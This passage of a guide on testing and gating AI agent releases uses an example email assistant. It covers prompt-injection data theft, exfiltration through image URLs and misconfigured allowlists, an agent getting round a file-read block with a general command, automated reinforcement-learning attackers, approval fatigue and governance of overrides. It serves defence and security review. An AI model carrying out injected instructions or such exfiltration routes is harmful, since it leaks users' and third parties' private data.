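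Bousetouane also sorts agents into four groups (blocked, not ready, ready with caveats, and ready). An agent that is ready with caveats may need monitoring, restrictions or further repairs. These conditions differ greatly, so a team using his groups would still have to write down which ones apply.

Residual risk is what remains after repairs and controls. A record of its acceptance should describe the exploit, the expected number of compromises and the controls that the estimate relies on. The acceptance should also have an expiry date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one. On that date, the developer has to repair the flaw, switch off the affected feature or ask for a new decision from whoever has the authority to accept the risk.

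### Which capability to remove

An attack that steals data depends on several conditions, and a developer can stop it by preventing any one of them. The email assistant has all three capabilities that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies as dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

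Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of data theft is to remove one of the three capabilities it requires: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or external communication. External communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the such attacks he had collected, usually by closing the route the data left by. He considers filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying messages until one gets through.

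The trifecta covers the theft of data, but an assistant that can't contact anyone could still delete the user's mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea to include such actions. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
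- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email agent. The agent lacks property A if it reads mail only from trusted senders, B if it has no access to private data (for example because it runs in a test environment), and C if it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that requires all three properties needs human approval, or some other reliable check, before it acts.

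Each version can fail. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, or a criminal may take over the colleague's account. An agent without private data can still send spam, and Meta lists spam among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

Limiting who an agent can email can fail to protect data even when the only allowed recipient is the user. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's inbox without approval. An injected instruction could make it write a message containing an external image whose web address included a download link for one of the user's files. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the image, which sent the link to the attacker.

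The Rule of Two is a good way to find dangerous combinations in a design, but the details of each restriction still need testing. It also doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as false information in a summary.

### Fewer permissions and less network access

Developers can reduce an agent's permissions to what the current user and task require. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of agent testing by NVIDIA's red team, in which the most common failure was a lack of control over who could use an agent. Several agents held one person's login details but took instructions from anyone authorised to use the company's internal network.

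Restricting an agent's permissions can fail because an agent often has several ways to do the same thing. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from opening certain files, including one that could hold passwords. In an attack Willison describes, the agent read the file with a general command instead. The email assistant may have the same problem if it can no longer send email but can still put a file's contents into a calendar invitation.

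Network limits can close some of these routes. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except to a short list of destinations the task requires. In its tests, good network limits made attacks slower and less reliable, but testers could still often persuade agents to reveal passwords and keys in the chat, which those limits don't block.

Sometimes the list of permitted destinations is itself the weakness. Willison's posts include three examples:

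- Claude Cowork, an office agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers. An attacker could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.
- Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list contained a web domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it themselves and received the data.

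The lists worked as designed in all three cases, but someone had trusted a destination without checking whether a stranger could collect data there. A developer should check this for every entry and recheck the list periodically, since a safe domain can later change owners.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing requests more strictly. Willison likes its design because the limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injected text from affecting ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief describes it as a trade-off for people at elevated risk, not for everyone. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined data thieves.

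### Users who approve everything

Confirmation prompts can be a compromise, since the agent keeps its capabilities and a person checks each dangerous action, but they work only if that person pays attention. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests.

Most of those requests were probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that people overlook dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

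Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts by default. Still, a developer would need good evidence before assuming that users of an email assistant would do much better.

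People may pay more attention when questions are rarer and more meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Send personnel file to an address you have never written to?" gives the user something specific to judge, unlike "Allow the assistant to use email?"

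Anthropic's auto mode replaces the approval prompts with a classifier that reviews each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking users for approval, but points out that it would still have allowed 11%.

In a separate test of prompt injection by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attacks on recent Claude models with auto mode succeeded. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the classifier's contribution, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

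An AI reviewer is useful as an additional check, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. It also warns that even if sending requires approval, the agent still has access to sensitive data, which might leak through another permitted route.

### A decision for 2 million users

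The compliance email can now serve as a worked example, again with illustrative numbers. The assistant has 2 million users. On each day of an attack, the share exposed is 0.05%. That is 1,000 users a day, and the exploit works on half of them. If the developer repairs the flaw three days after the attack begins, the formula for expected compromises gives

2,000,000 × 0.05% × 50% × 3 = 1,500.

A control that stops 90% of these compromises would leave 150. A pilot with 5,000 users and no such control would have about 4.

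These figures assume that someone has found the exploit and is using it, and that each exposed user faces one attempt. If the attacker sent everyone a second copy and the attempts were independent, 75% of the exposed users, or 2,250, would be compromised. The three days include the time needed to discover the attack, so the fourth of the five questions matters here. If nobody noticed the attack for a week, discovery and repair might take ten days in all, and 5,000 users would be compromised at one attempt each.

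The estimate of 150 depends on why the control fails one time in ten. If the control is a confirmation screen and one user in ten approves without reading, 150 is about right. But if it is a filter that recognises 90% of malicious messages, an attacker who adapts to it could bring the expected number back to almost 1,500. The developer should also test whether the control stops 90% of attacks. If users caught only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, about 1,300 compromises would remain.

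Exposure is the least certain of these numbers, and the table shows the effect of an error of ten times in either direction.

| Users exposed each day | Full release, no control | Full release, 90% control | 5,000-user pilot, no control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 150 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 0.05% | 1,500 | 150 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 15,000 | 1,500 | 38 |

How much this error matters depends on what the exploit can do. Suppose first that it can only move newsletters to the wrong folder, and that each case costs $1 to fix. The expected cost is $1,500, or $15,000 if exposure is ten times higher. The developer can reasonably release the assistant to everyone and accept the risk until the next scheduled update.

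Now suppose the exploit deletes ordinary messages, which the developer can restore from a backup, and the support team can restore 500 mailboxes in an acceptable time. With the 90% control, the team could handle the expected 150 cases. At ten times the exposure there would be 1,500 cases, and many users would wait far too long. A full release is therefore hard to justify until the developer has a better estimate of exposure. The pilot would produce only about 38 cases even at the higher exposure, so the developer should release to a limited group and measure how often the assistants read mail from strangers.

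The personnel file leak is different because nobody can undo it. A full release with the control would still have 150 leaks. The pilot would have about 4 leaks without the control and, assuming that leaks are independent, a 31% chance of at least one with it. The employees in those files never agreed to join a pilot. Even if the exposure were ten times lower, a full release with the control would leak about 15 files, so a better exposure estimate wouldn't change the decision to block the release or remove the capability.

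The error could also be larger than tenfold. A single mailing that reached 10% of users, as in the earlier example of a purchased address list, could compromise 100,000 assistants before the developer could react. For an irreversible action, the developer should therefore work out the consequences of such an attack as well as an average one.

The email assistant is still useful without unrestricted sending, so the developer doesn't need to block it completely. It could release a version with these limits, all of which work outside the model:

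- The mail server delivers the assistant's messages only to addresses that the user has approved in the account settings, and removes external images from them.
- The assistant can't open web links or create calendar invitations.
- Deleted messages go to a folder that the assistant can't empty.
- The mail program lists the sender and subject of every new message below the assistant's summary, so that the assistant can't hide one.

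Testers then have to attack this new configuration. Even if the limits hold, the compliance email may still fool the model half the time, and an attacker could use it to insert false statements into a summary. A named person has to accept that remaining risk for a limited time, such as 60 days. If the developer hasn't repaired the weakness by then, it has to switch off summaries of mail from unknown senders or make the decision again.

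## Repairing the failure, testing again and widening access

The restricted email assistant is safer, but its model still obeys the fake compliance email half the time. The developer has to repair that weakness and check that the repair works before letting the assistant write to new addresses again.

### What counts as a fix

The quickest response is to have a mail filter reject the compliance email. The filter can start within minutes, which is useful during an attack, but it is only a stopgap because the attacker can reword the message.

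The developer could instead train the model against a whole family of attacks, such as messages in which a stranger claims official authority. This training can protect against wordings nobody has tried yet, but an attack based on a different idea may still work.

Removing the path to harm, as the mail server does by blocking personnel files, is the repair that relies least on the model. It still fails if the attacker finds another way to get the file out.

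Because these repairs fail in different ways, they need different retests.

| Repair | Original exploit | New attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one message | The filter stops every copy | Small rewordings, some of which will probably work | Genuine compliance notices still arrive |
| Train the model | 100 reruns on fresh copies all fail | An adaptive attacker, including ideas left out of training | The full set of tasks, with and without an attack in the mailbox |
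| Remove the path | The file never leaves, even if the model obeys | Other routes, such as calendar invitations and web links | Tasks that used the blocked route |

Any of these repairs also changes the configuration that the testers froze, so the earlier results no longer apply and the testers have to run the whole test on the assistant again.

### Training on a larger collection of attacks

Developers often train a model on the attacks their own testers found. In three of four comparisons, finding more attacks made the model less safe, according to research that Zorz (2026) covered for the news site Help Net Security in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

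*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model that learns to write injections by trial and error, with a reward whenever one works. *PISmith* (2026) reports that, in its developers' own tests, the attacker had a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, on which every fixed attack failed.

The researchers ran both tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

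They used two training methods. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions and gets a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The researchers tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that had not appeared in training. One was fixed, and the other two could revise their messages over about 250 attempts. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack tool.

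| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

The evidence that a larger collection made agents easier to hijack comes mostly from the first row. The other differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks, and one of them is in the opposite direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks). The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages overstate how often attacks would succeed on typical tasks.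 The study compares one collection with another, so it doesn't show that training left any agent more vulnerable than no training would have.

PIPETTE collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and produced the most secure agents in every row, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He and colleagues think the problem is a lack of variety. Once an attacking tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that trick. The model may then train on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

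To measure variety, the researchers had a language model describe the trick in each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring strategies. Another model graded how well the known strategies explained a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward of

1 − (the share of the attack that known strategies explain)

if the attack works, and nothing if it fails. Repeating an old trick in new words therefore earns almost no extra reward.

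By this measure, the share of unseen attacks explained by the strategies in RL-Hammer's and PISmith's collections stopped growing early in training, while PIPETTE's share kept growing. The researchers had not checked the grading model against human judgement, and they don't claim that low variety is the only cause of the difference. Still, a developer has good reason to count the distinct ideas in its training set as well as the successful attacks.

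Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training, but only about 16% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. Its low hijacking rates are therefore weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because an agent that often abandons tasks is also hard to hijack.

PIPETTE's own training method largely avoided this loss. Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks after this training. The method teaches the agent to check whether outside text is meant to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also compares how likely each word of the agent's response would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it, then rewards words that are more likely under the first instruction.

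### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI uses a similar cycle for its Atlas browser. The company trains an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, and the attacker tries out messages on a simulated copy of the agent. OpenAI chose this method partly because a serious attack can take many steps, and its success or failure may be clear only at the end. OpenAI says its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

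When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent against them, giving priority to attacks the current agent fails to resist. It also studies records of those attacks to find repairs outside the model, such as better monitoring or different safety instructions. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same cycle.

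The results from He and colleagues suggest that if the attacker kept finding versions of the same trick, OpenAI would have plenty of training examples but might gain little protection. The attacker did find strategies that human testers had missed, which is some evidence of variety, but OpenAI doesn't publish a measure of it. A developer that copies this approach should keep some kinds of attack out of training, so that the retest can show whether the model has learned to resist attacks unlike those it was trained on.

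### Retesting the repaired agent

Replaying old attacks can hide a large difference between two repairs. He and colleagues compared their method, PIPETTE, with another form of training, SecOPD, on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time against the PIPETTE-trained agent and 0.52% of the time against the SecOPD-trained agent. Against the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, the PIPETTE-trained agent failed on 5% of the 40 difficult tasks, while the SecOPD-trained agent failed on 30%.

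The adaptive attacker has to target the repaired agent, because a repair can introduce new weaknesses. He et al. note that their single round of attack and training can't reveal these. Their attacker was also a small model with limited attempts, and a stronger one might do better. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI similarly added new attacks, which it had developed with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to a benchmark's standard set.

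Testers should check whether an agent can complete ordinary tasks with an attack in the mailbox as well as without one. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a filter that discards any material it classifies as suspicious. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 63.9% of its tasks with the filter, slightly more than without it. Under one fixed attack, the filter stopped nearly every hijacking, but Qwen3-4B completed only 16.2% of its tasks. A stranger might be able to disable an email assistant with such a filter just by sending it a suspicious message.

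An average can also hide what a repair has broken. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore compares the old and new versions task by task, listing the tasks that went from fail to pass and from pass to fail. For example, an assistant that improves from 54 correct tasks to 55 may have gained seven and lost six. Some of the six losses may be due to chance, so testers should rerun those tasks. But if one of them tests whether the assistant asks before deleting a message, the small overall gain should not reassure testers.

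*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) proposes a complete rule for updates to a personal assistant. A repaired version needs at least five completed runs, a risk score of no more than 0.1 in any category, and no more risk than the version it would replace. It must also be at least as useful, or nearly as successful at lower cost. The developer can make at most two repairs per attempt, and keeps the current version if no repaired version passes. A confirmed failure that involved unauthorised disclosure blocks the update even after a repair.

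The limit on repairs is sensible, because a developer that keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the same test may end up fixing only the test cases. But five runs are too few to retest a known exploit. If the compliance email failed five times in a row, its true success rate could still be 45%, only slightly below the original 50%.

### What two government institutes found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how outsiders can help find and repair failures. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. CAISI's team had received early access, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the released version.

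CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first CAISI thought the product's other security measures made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack that got past several AI-based protections, and the full chain worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

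VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's own testers, 16 security researchers with PhDs, had 40 hours to test ChatGPT Agent and found seven exploits that worked broadly. CAISI's attack chain required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI, and its team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. A developer that dismisses a flaw because another control blocks it should keep a record of the flaw, in case a later tester gets around that control.

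OpenAI doesn't say which part of the chain it repaired. One day is enough to fix many software bugs, but probably not to retrain a model and test it properly, so the underlying model may have remained just as easy to hijack. OpenAI made another quick repair in June 2026. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes an overly permissive setting in OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents. An employee who fell for a phishing message could unknowingly launch an agent under the attacker's control. The security firm Zenity disclosed the flaw on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8, according to SecurityWeek.

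UK AISI's work was slower and more repetitive. From May 2025, it tested the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help cause biological harm. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The teams met about once a week through the release of both products. This is a capability gate, but the same method would also suit a security gate.

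OpenAI gave the institute much more access than a criminal would have. The institute's testers could use models without some of the usual guardrails, read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and switch off individual safeguards to test the others. OpenAI also disabled the system that would have banned their accounts.

The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed configuration mistakes that tests of the model alone might have missed. These mistakes let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

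The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked across many forbidden requests required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban anyone who tried. Bans would protect the email assistant less, because a stranger who sends a malicious email may have no account to ban, unless they used one to practice the attack.

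CAISI (2025) confirmed in a short statement that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in partnership with the UK institute. The details come from OpenAI, which gives no success rates from before and after the repairs. The UK institute's repeated rounds are still a better model for retesting than a single check of the original attack, because testers could look for a way around each repair.

### Widening access in stages

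Suppose the repaired email assistant passes its retest, and the developer wants to let it write to new addresses again. The developer can begin with what Qi and colleagues call shadow mode, in which an agent works on real input but has no real effects. The assistant reads actual mail and decides what to send, but the software holds each message and records it for review. This can reveal mistakes that don't occur with artificial mailboxes. Because the records contain private mail, the developer needs the users' permission and strict limits on who can read the records.

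The next stage is a canary release, in which a small group gets the real product and the developer watches for problems before expanding access. In the illustrative plan below, the evidence required grows with the number of users. The last column assumes the earlier exposure rate of 0.05% of users a day, an attack lasting three days, and the highest success rate consistent with the clean reruns of the compliance email.

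| Stage | Users | Clean reruns required | Leaks in a three-day attack, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without real effects | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Small group | 5,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Wider group | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 2,000,000 | 3,000 | 3 |

These limits depend on the exposure estimate and apply only to the known exploit, not to new attacks. If the developer considers three leaks too many, the mail server's block on personnel files has to stay, regardless of the rerun results.

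Developers can find the cause of a problem more easily if they don't add users and permissions at the same time. According to TechInformed, guidance on adopting agents from CISA (2026) and five partner agencies recommends starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data before giving agents more autonomy. The email assistant, for example, could be allowed to send meeting times to new addresses before it is allowed to send them attachments.

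The developer should set the conditions for moving on, stopping and withdrawing before the first stage begins. For example:

- **Advance** after 30 days if there has been no forbidden action, measured exposure is no higher than the plan assumed, and a new round of adaptive testing finds no repeatable exploit.
- **Stop expanding** if the assistant tries to contact unusual addresses, the mail server blocks more messages than expected, or users report actions they didn't request.
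- **Withdraw the ability to write to new addresses** from every user if an attacker causes one confirmed leak, or if testers find a repeatable exploit that the remaining controls don't stop.

Automatic checks alone may miss a decline in an agent's performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a fault in a pre-release version of an agent that affected quality rather than security. It cut a human reviewer's average rating from 8.5 to 3.9, while scores on a technical checklist barely changed. The fault never reached the public version, but nobody recorded whether the reviews or the engineers' own tests led to its removal.

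The developer has to be able to withdraw the agent quickly. If the original exploit still worked half the time, a full release would leak about 500 files a day during an attack, or roughly 21 an hour. The developer therefore needs a switch it has already tested and someone available to use it at night. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a system that connects monitoring alerts to a circuit breaker that suspends the agent.

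If a security repair goes wrong, the developer should return to the restricted assistant, which can write only to approved addresses. Software teams often restore the previous version after a bad release, but that could be a mistake here because the version before the repair still follows the instructions in the compliance email.

### Why a quiet pilot proves little

A small pilot limits harm, but it gives determined attackers little reason to attack. Suppose that developing an exploit costs $20,000, each stolen file is worth $20 to the attacker, and a mass mailing reaches 10% of users and works half the time. With 5,000 users, the attacker would steal 250 files worth $5,000 and lose money, but with 2 million users, the stolen files would be worth $2 million.

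A month without a leak could mean that the assistant resisted every attack or that nobody attacked. Extending the pilot to six months wouldn't settle which, because attackers may be waiting for a larger release. Some attackers target small groups, especially groups that hold valuable information, but the developer can't count on their attacks to reveal a flaw.

The pilot is still good evidence about ordinary use, including how often the assistant reads mail from strangers, whether users notice warnings, and how quickly the support team responds. But the developer has to recruit attackers to get evidence about attacks. It could pay outside testers throughout the pilot or enter the agent in a public competition, which CAISI considers a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

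The developer could also send harmless test attacks to pilot users who have agreed to receive them, such as an email that asks the assistant to send a code word to an address the developer owns. If 300 independent test attacks all failed, the developer could use the rule of three to estimate that similar attacks succeed less than about 1% of the time. It would also learn whether its monitoring detected the attacks.

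### Changes that reopen the gate

A change to the tested configuration makes the old result unreliable. The configuration includes approval policies, which *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* lists among the things a release must identify. Removing a confirmation screen changes these policies and therefore requires another security test, unlike a cosmetic change such as a new button colour.

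The developer can match the retest to the change. A good minimum is to replay past incidents, successful attacks and artificial edge cases whenever the model, its memory rules or the software around its tools changes, as Qi and colleagues recommend. A new model needs the full test, including adaptive attacks, because it may fail in ways the old one didn't. For a new tool, testers should concentrate on what an attacker could do with it, alone or combined with the existing tools.

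A new permission can make an old finding more serious even if the model stays the same. Suppose the developer accepted the risk of an exploit that could only insert a false sentence into a summary. If the assistant is later allowed to pay invoices, the same exploit might change a bank account number. The developer therefore has to reconsider every accepted risk whenever the assistant gains a permission.

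Sometimes the developer doesn't know that anything has changed. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday. The model's provider then updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. The developer finds out from customer complaints.

A daily test would catch a fall that large, but a small loss of security is harder to detect. If an attack's success rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, 100 runs would still have a 37% chance of showing no successes. The developer should therefore treat an unexplained change in ordinary performance as a sign that the model may have changed, and repeat the security test even if the daily attacks all fail.

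The developer may also need to reconsider its release decision when the agent hasn't changed. If researchers publish an attack that works on a rival's assistant, the developer should try the attack on its own released version that day. If the attack works repeatedly and could cause serious harm, the developer should withdraw the affected capability while it prepares a repair.

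## Who decides, and how the gate fits the release process

Suppose a tester finds on Thursday that the email assistant will send a personnel file to a stranger, and the company plans to launch it on Monday. The product manager has promised customers that date, and the security team hasn't seen the finding. If nobody has decided in advance who can stop the launch, it will probably go ahead, because only stopping it requires someone to act.

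### From the tester to the decision

Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* describes a simple gate for companies that build agents with Microsoft's tools. Each company decides which attacks a new agent must face, how severe a finding must be to count as a failure, and who reviews the results. Developers submit their results to a security review team before the agent goes live. A finding above the severity threshold blocks the agent until the developers fix the problem and rerun the test.

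This gate has a weak point, because developers submit their own results. A team that ran five scans could submit only the cleanest one. Reviewers should therefore also see a list of every scan and the raw logs.

A larger organisation needs more steps. The table shows one possible arrangement for the email assistant.

| Step | Who does it | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | The tester | The message, the configuration, the full log and the result of every rerun |
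| Grade it | A security reviewer outside the product team | The severity, the expected number of compromises and any doubts about either |
| Block the release | The head of security, who must do so if the assistant misses the pass mark | The condition that the assistant failed |
| Propose a remedy | The product team | The repair or restriction, and what users would lose |
| Approve the remedy | The head of security, after a retest | The retest results and the new configuration |
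| Overrule the block | The chief executive, who must inform a board committee | The reasons, the objections and an expiry date |

The tester should enter the finding directly into a register that the product team can read but can't edit. The release then stays on hold while people argue about the grade, because otherwise the product team could win the argument by prolonging it until launch day.

The register should also cover the agent itself. Bousetouane says an organisation has to know who owns each agent, who approved it, what it may do, how to withdraw it and when to reassess it. Without a named owner, a finding made six months after launch may not reach anyone who can act on it.

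A tester whose finding is dropped needs another way to raise it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advice given to management, with some limits for sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. Anthropic updated its reporting policy in March 2026 to add channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally helps when a tester doesn't know whether a colleague has broken a rule or just made a judgement the tester disagrees with.

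### Why the product team shouldn't judge alone

Even an honest product team has to make close calls, such as whether the mailbox in the test is realistic, whether an attack that worked twice in 100 reruns matters, and whether a real user would have noticed. A team that has worked on the assistant for a year, and whose bonuses may depend on the launch, will tend to decide these questions in its own favour.

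A second reviewer helps only if that person judges independently. If, for example, each reviewer wrongly dismisses one serious finding in five, two independent reviewers would both dismiss only one in 25. But if the second reviewer reads only the product team's summary, the two will tend to make the same mistakes and could still both dismiss close to one in five.

The product team still has to take part, because it knows how people use the assistant. It may be able to show that the attack depends on a setting no customer has, or that a proposed restriction would make the product useless. It should give this evidence to the reviewer but should not be able to change the grade.

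Security reviewers are also biased. They may block too many releases because people will blame them for a leak but probably not for a month's delay. The person who can overrule them should therefore be responsible for both leaks and delays. That should be the chief executive or a deputy with similarly broad duties, since a sales director is responsible mainly for revenue and a head of security mainly for incidents.

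### What an override should require

The person who overrules a block is claiming that releasing the agent with a known exploit is better than waiting. A useful record makes that claim specific enough for someone to check later. Like any record of an accepted risk, it needs the expected number of compromises and an expiry date. It should also contain:

- the repairs and restrictions that the company considered, and why it rejected each one
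- the people who would be harmed, especially those who don't use the product
- the head of security's opinion in that person's own words
- the events that would end the override before its expiry date.

"Business need" alone does not justify an override, because every delayed product has one. An override is easiest to defend when the version already in use is worse. Suppose customers have an assistant that follows a known malicious message half the time. An update fixes this, but testers find another message that works on the update 5% of the time. If 1,000 users a day were exposed to either attack, the old version would leak 500 files a day and the update 50. Blocking the update would leave users with the more dangerous product. The company should still consider switching off sending in both versions until it has a better fix.

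The board committee should see every override, along with the number of blocks. If executives overrule nine blocks out of ten, either the pass mark is wrong or nobody takes the gate seriously. The committee should also learn what happened after each override, because the company can't tell whether its overrides were reasonable without comparing its predictions with the results.

### What the large developers' rules cover

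The largest AI developers publish rules about when they will hold back a model. Most of these rules are capability gates, which depend on what a model can do, so they were not written for failures such as an agent leaking a personnel file.

OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve.

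A failed adversarial test can block a release under these rules if it shows that the safeguards don't work. For example, testers might find a reliable way to make a highly capable model help with a biological weapon. The framework also considers severe harm caused by a model that an attacker has subverted, so hijacking can count, but only if the harm is enormous. At the illustrative cost of $10,000 per leaked file, the email assistant, which has only 2 million users, would have to leak 20 million files to cause $200 billion in damage.

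OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold, because the company wrote it to meet legal requirements. OpenAI published it in May 2026 and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. When OpenAI accepts the risk, it records a justification and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it.

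A very large hijacking attack could approach this threshold. In the earlier example of a mailing that reached 10% of users and worked half the time, 100,000 leaks at $10,000 each would cost $1 billion. Even that attack might not fit any of the document's four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An ordinary hijacking flaw is far below the threshold, so the decision falls to product security review.

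The other developers' rules have a similar focus. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, is built around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it provides for outside review of those reports.

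The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a "critical capability level" for severe misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and required protections that reduced any high or critical risk in these areas to medium or low. Microsoft's guidance on testing new agents is much closer to what the email assistant needs, but it is advice to customers and doesn't cover when Microsoft would block one of its own products.

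### Who has the final word

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The panel has expertise but little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the panel, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check because it can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary.

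The chief executive should make the final decision because this makes it clear who is responsible, and because a panel with a veto could hold up releases for weak reasons. However, the chief executive also wants the product to succeed, so the arrangement depends heavily on the board. If the chief executive decides against the panel's advice, he or she should tell the board before the release, while the board can still prevent irreversible harm.

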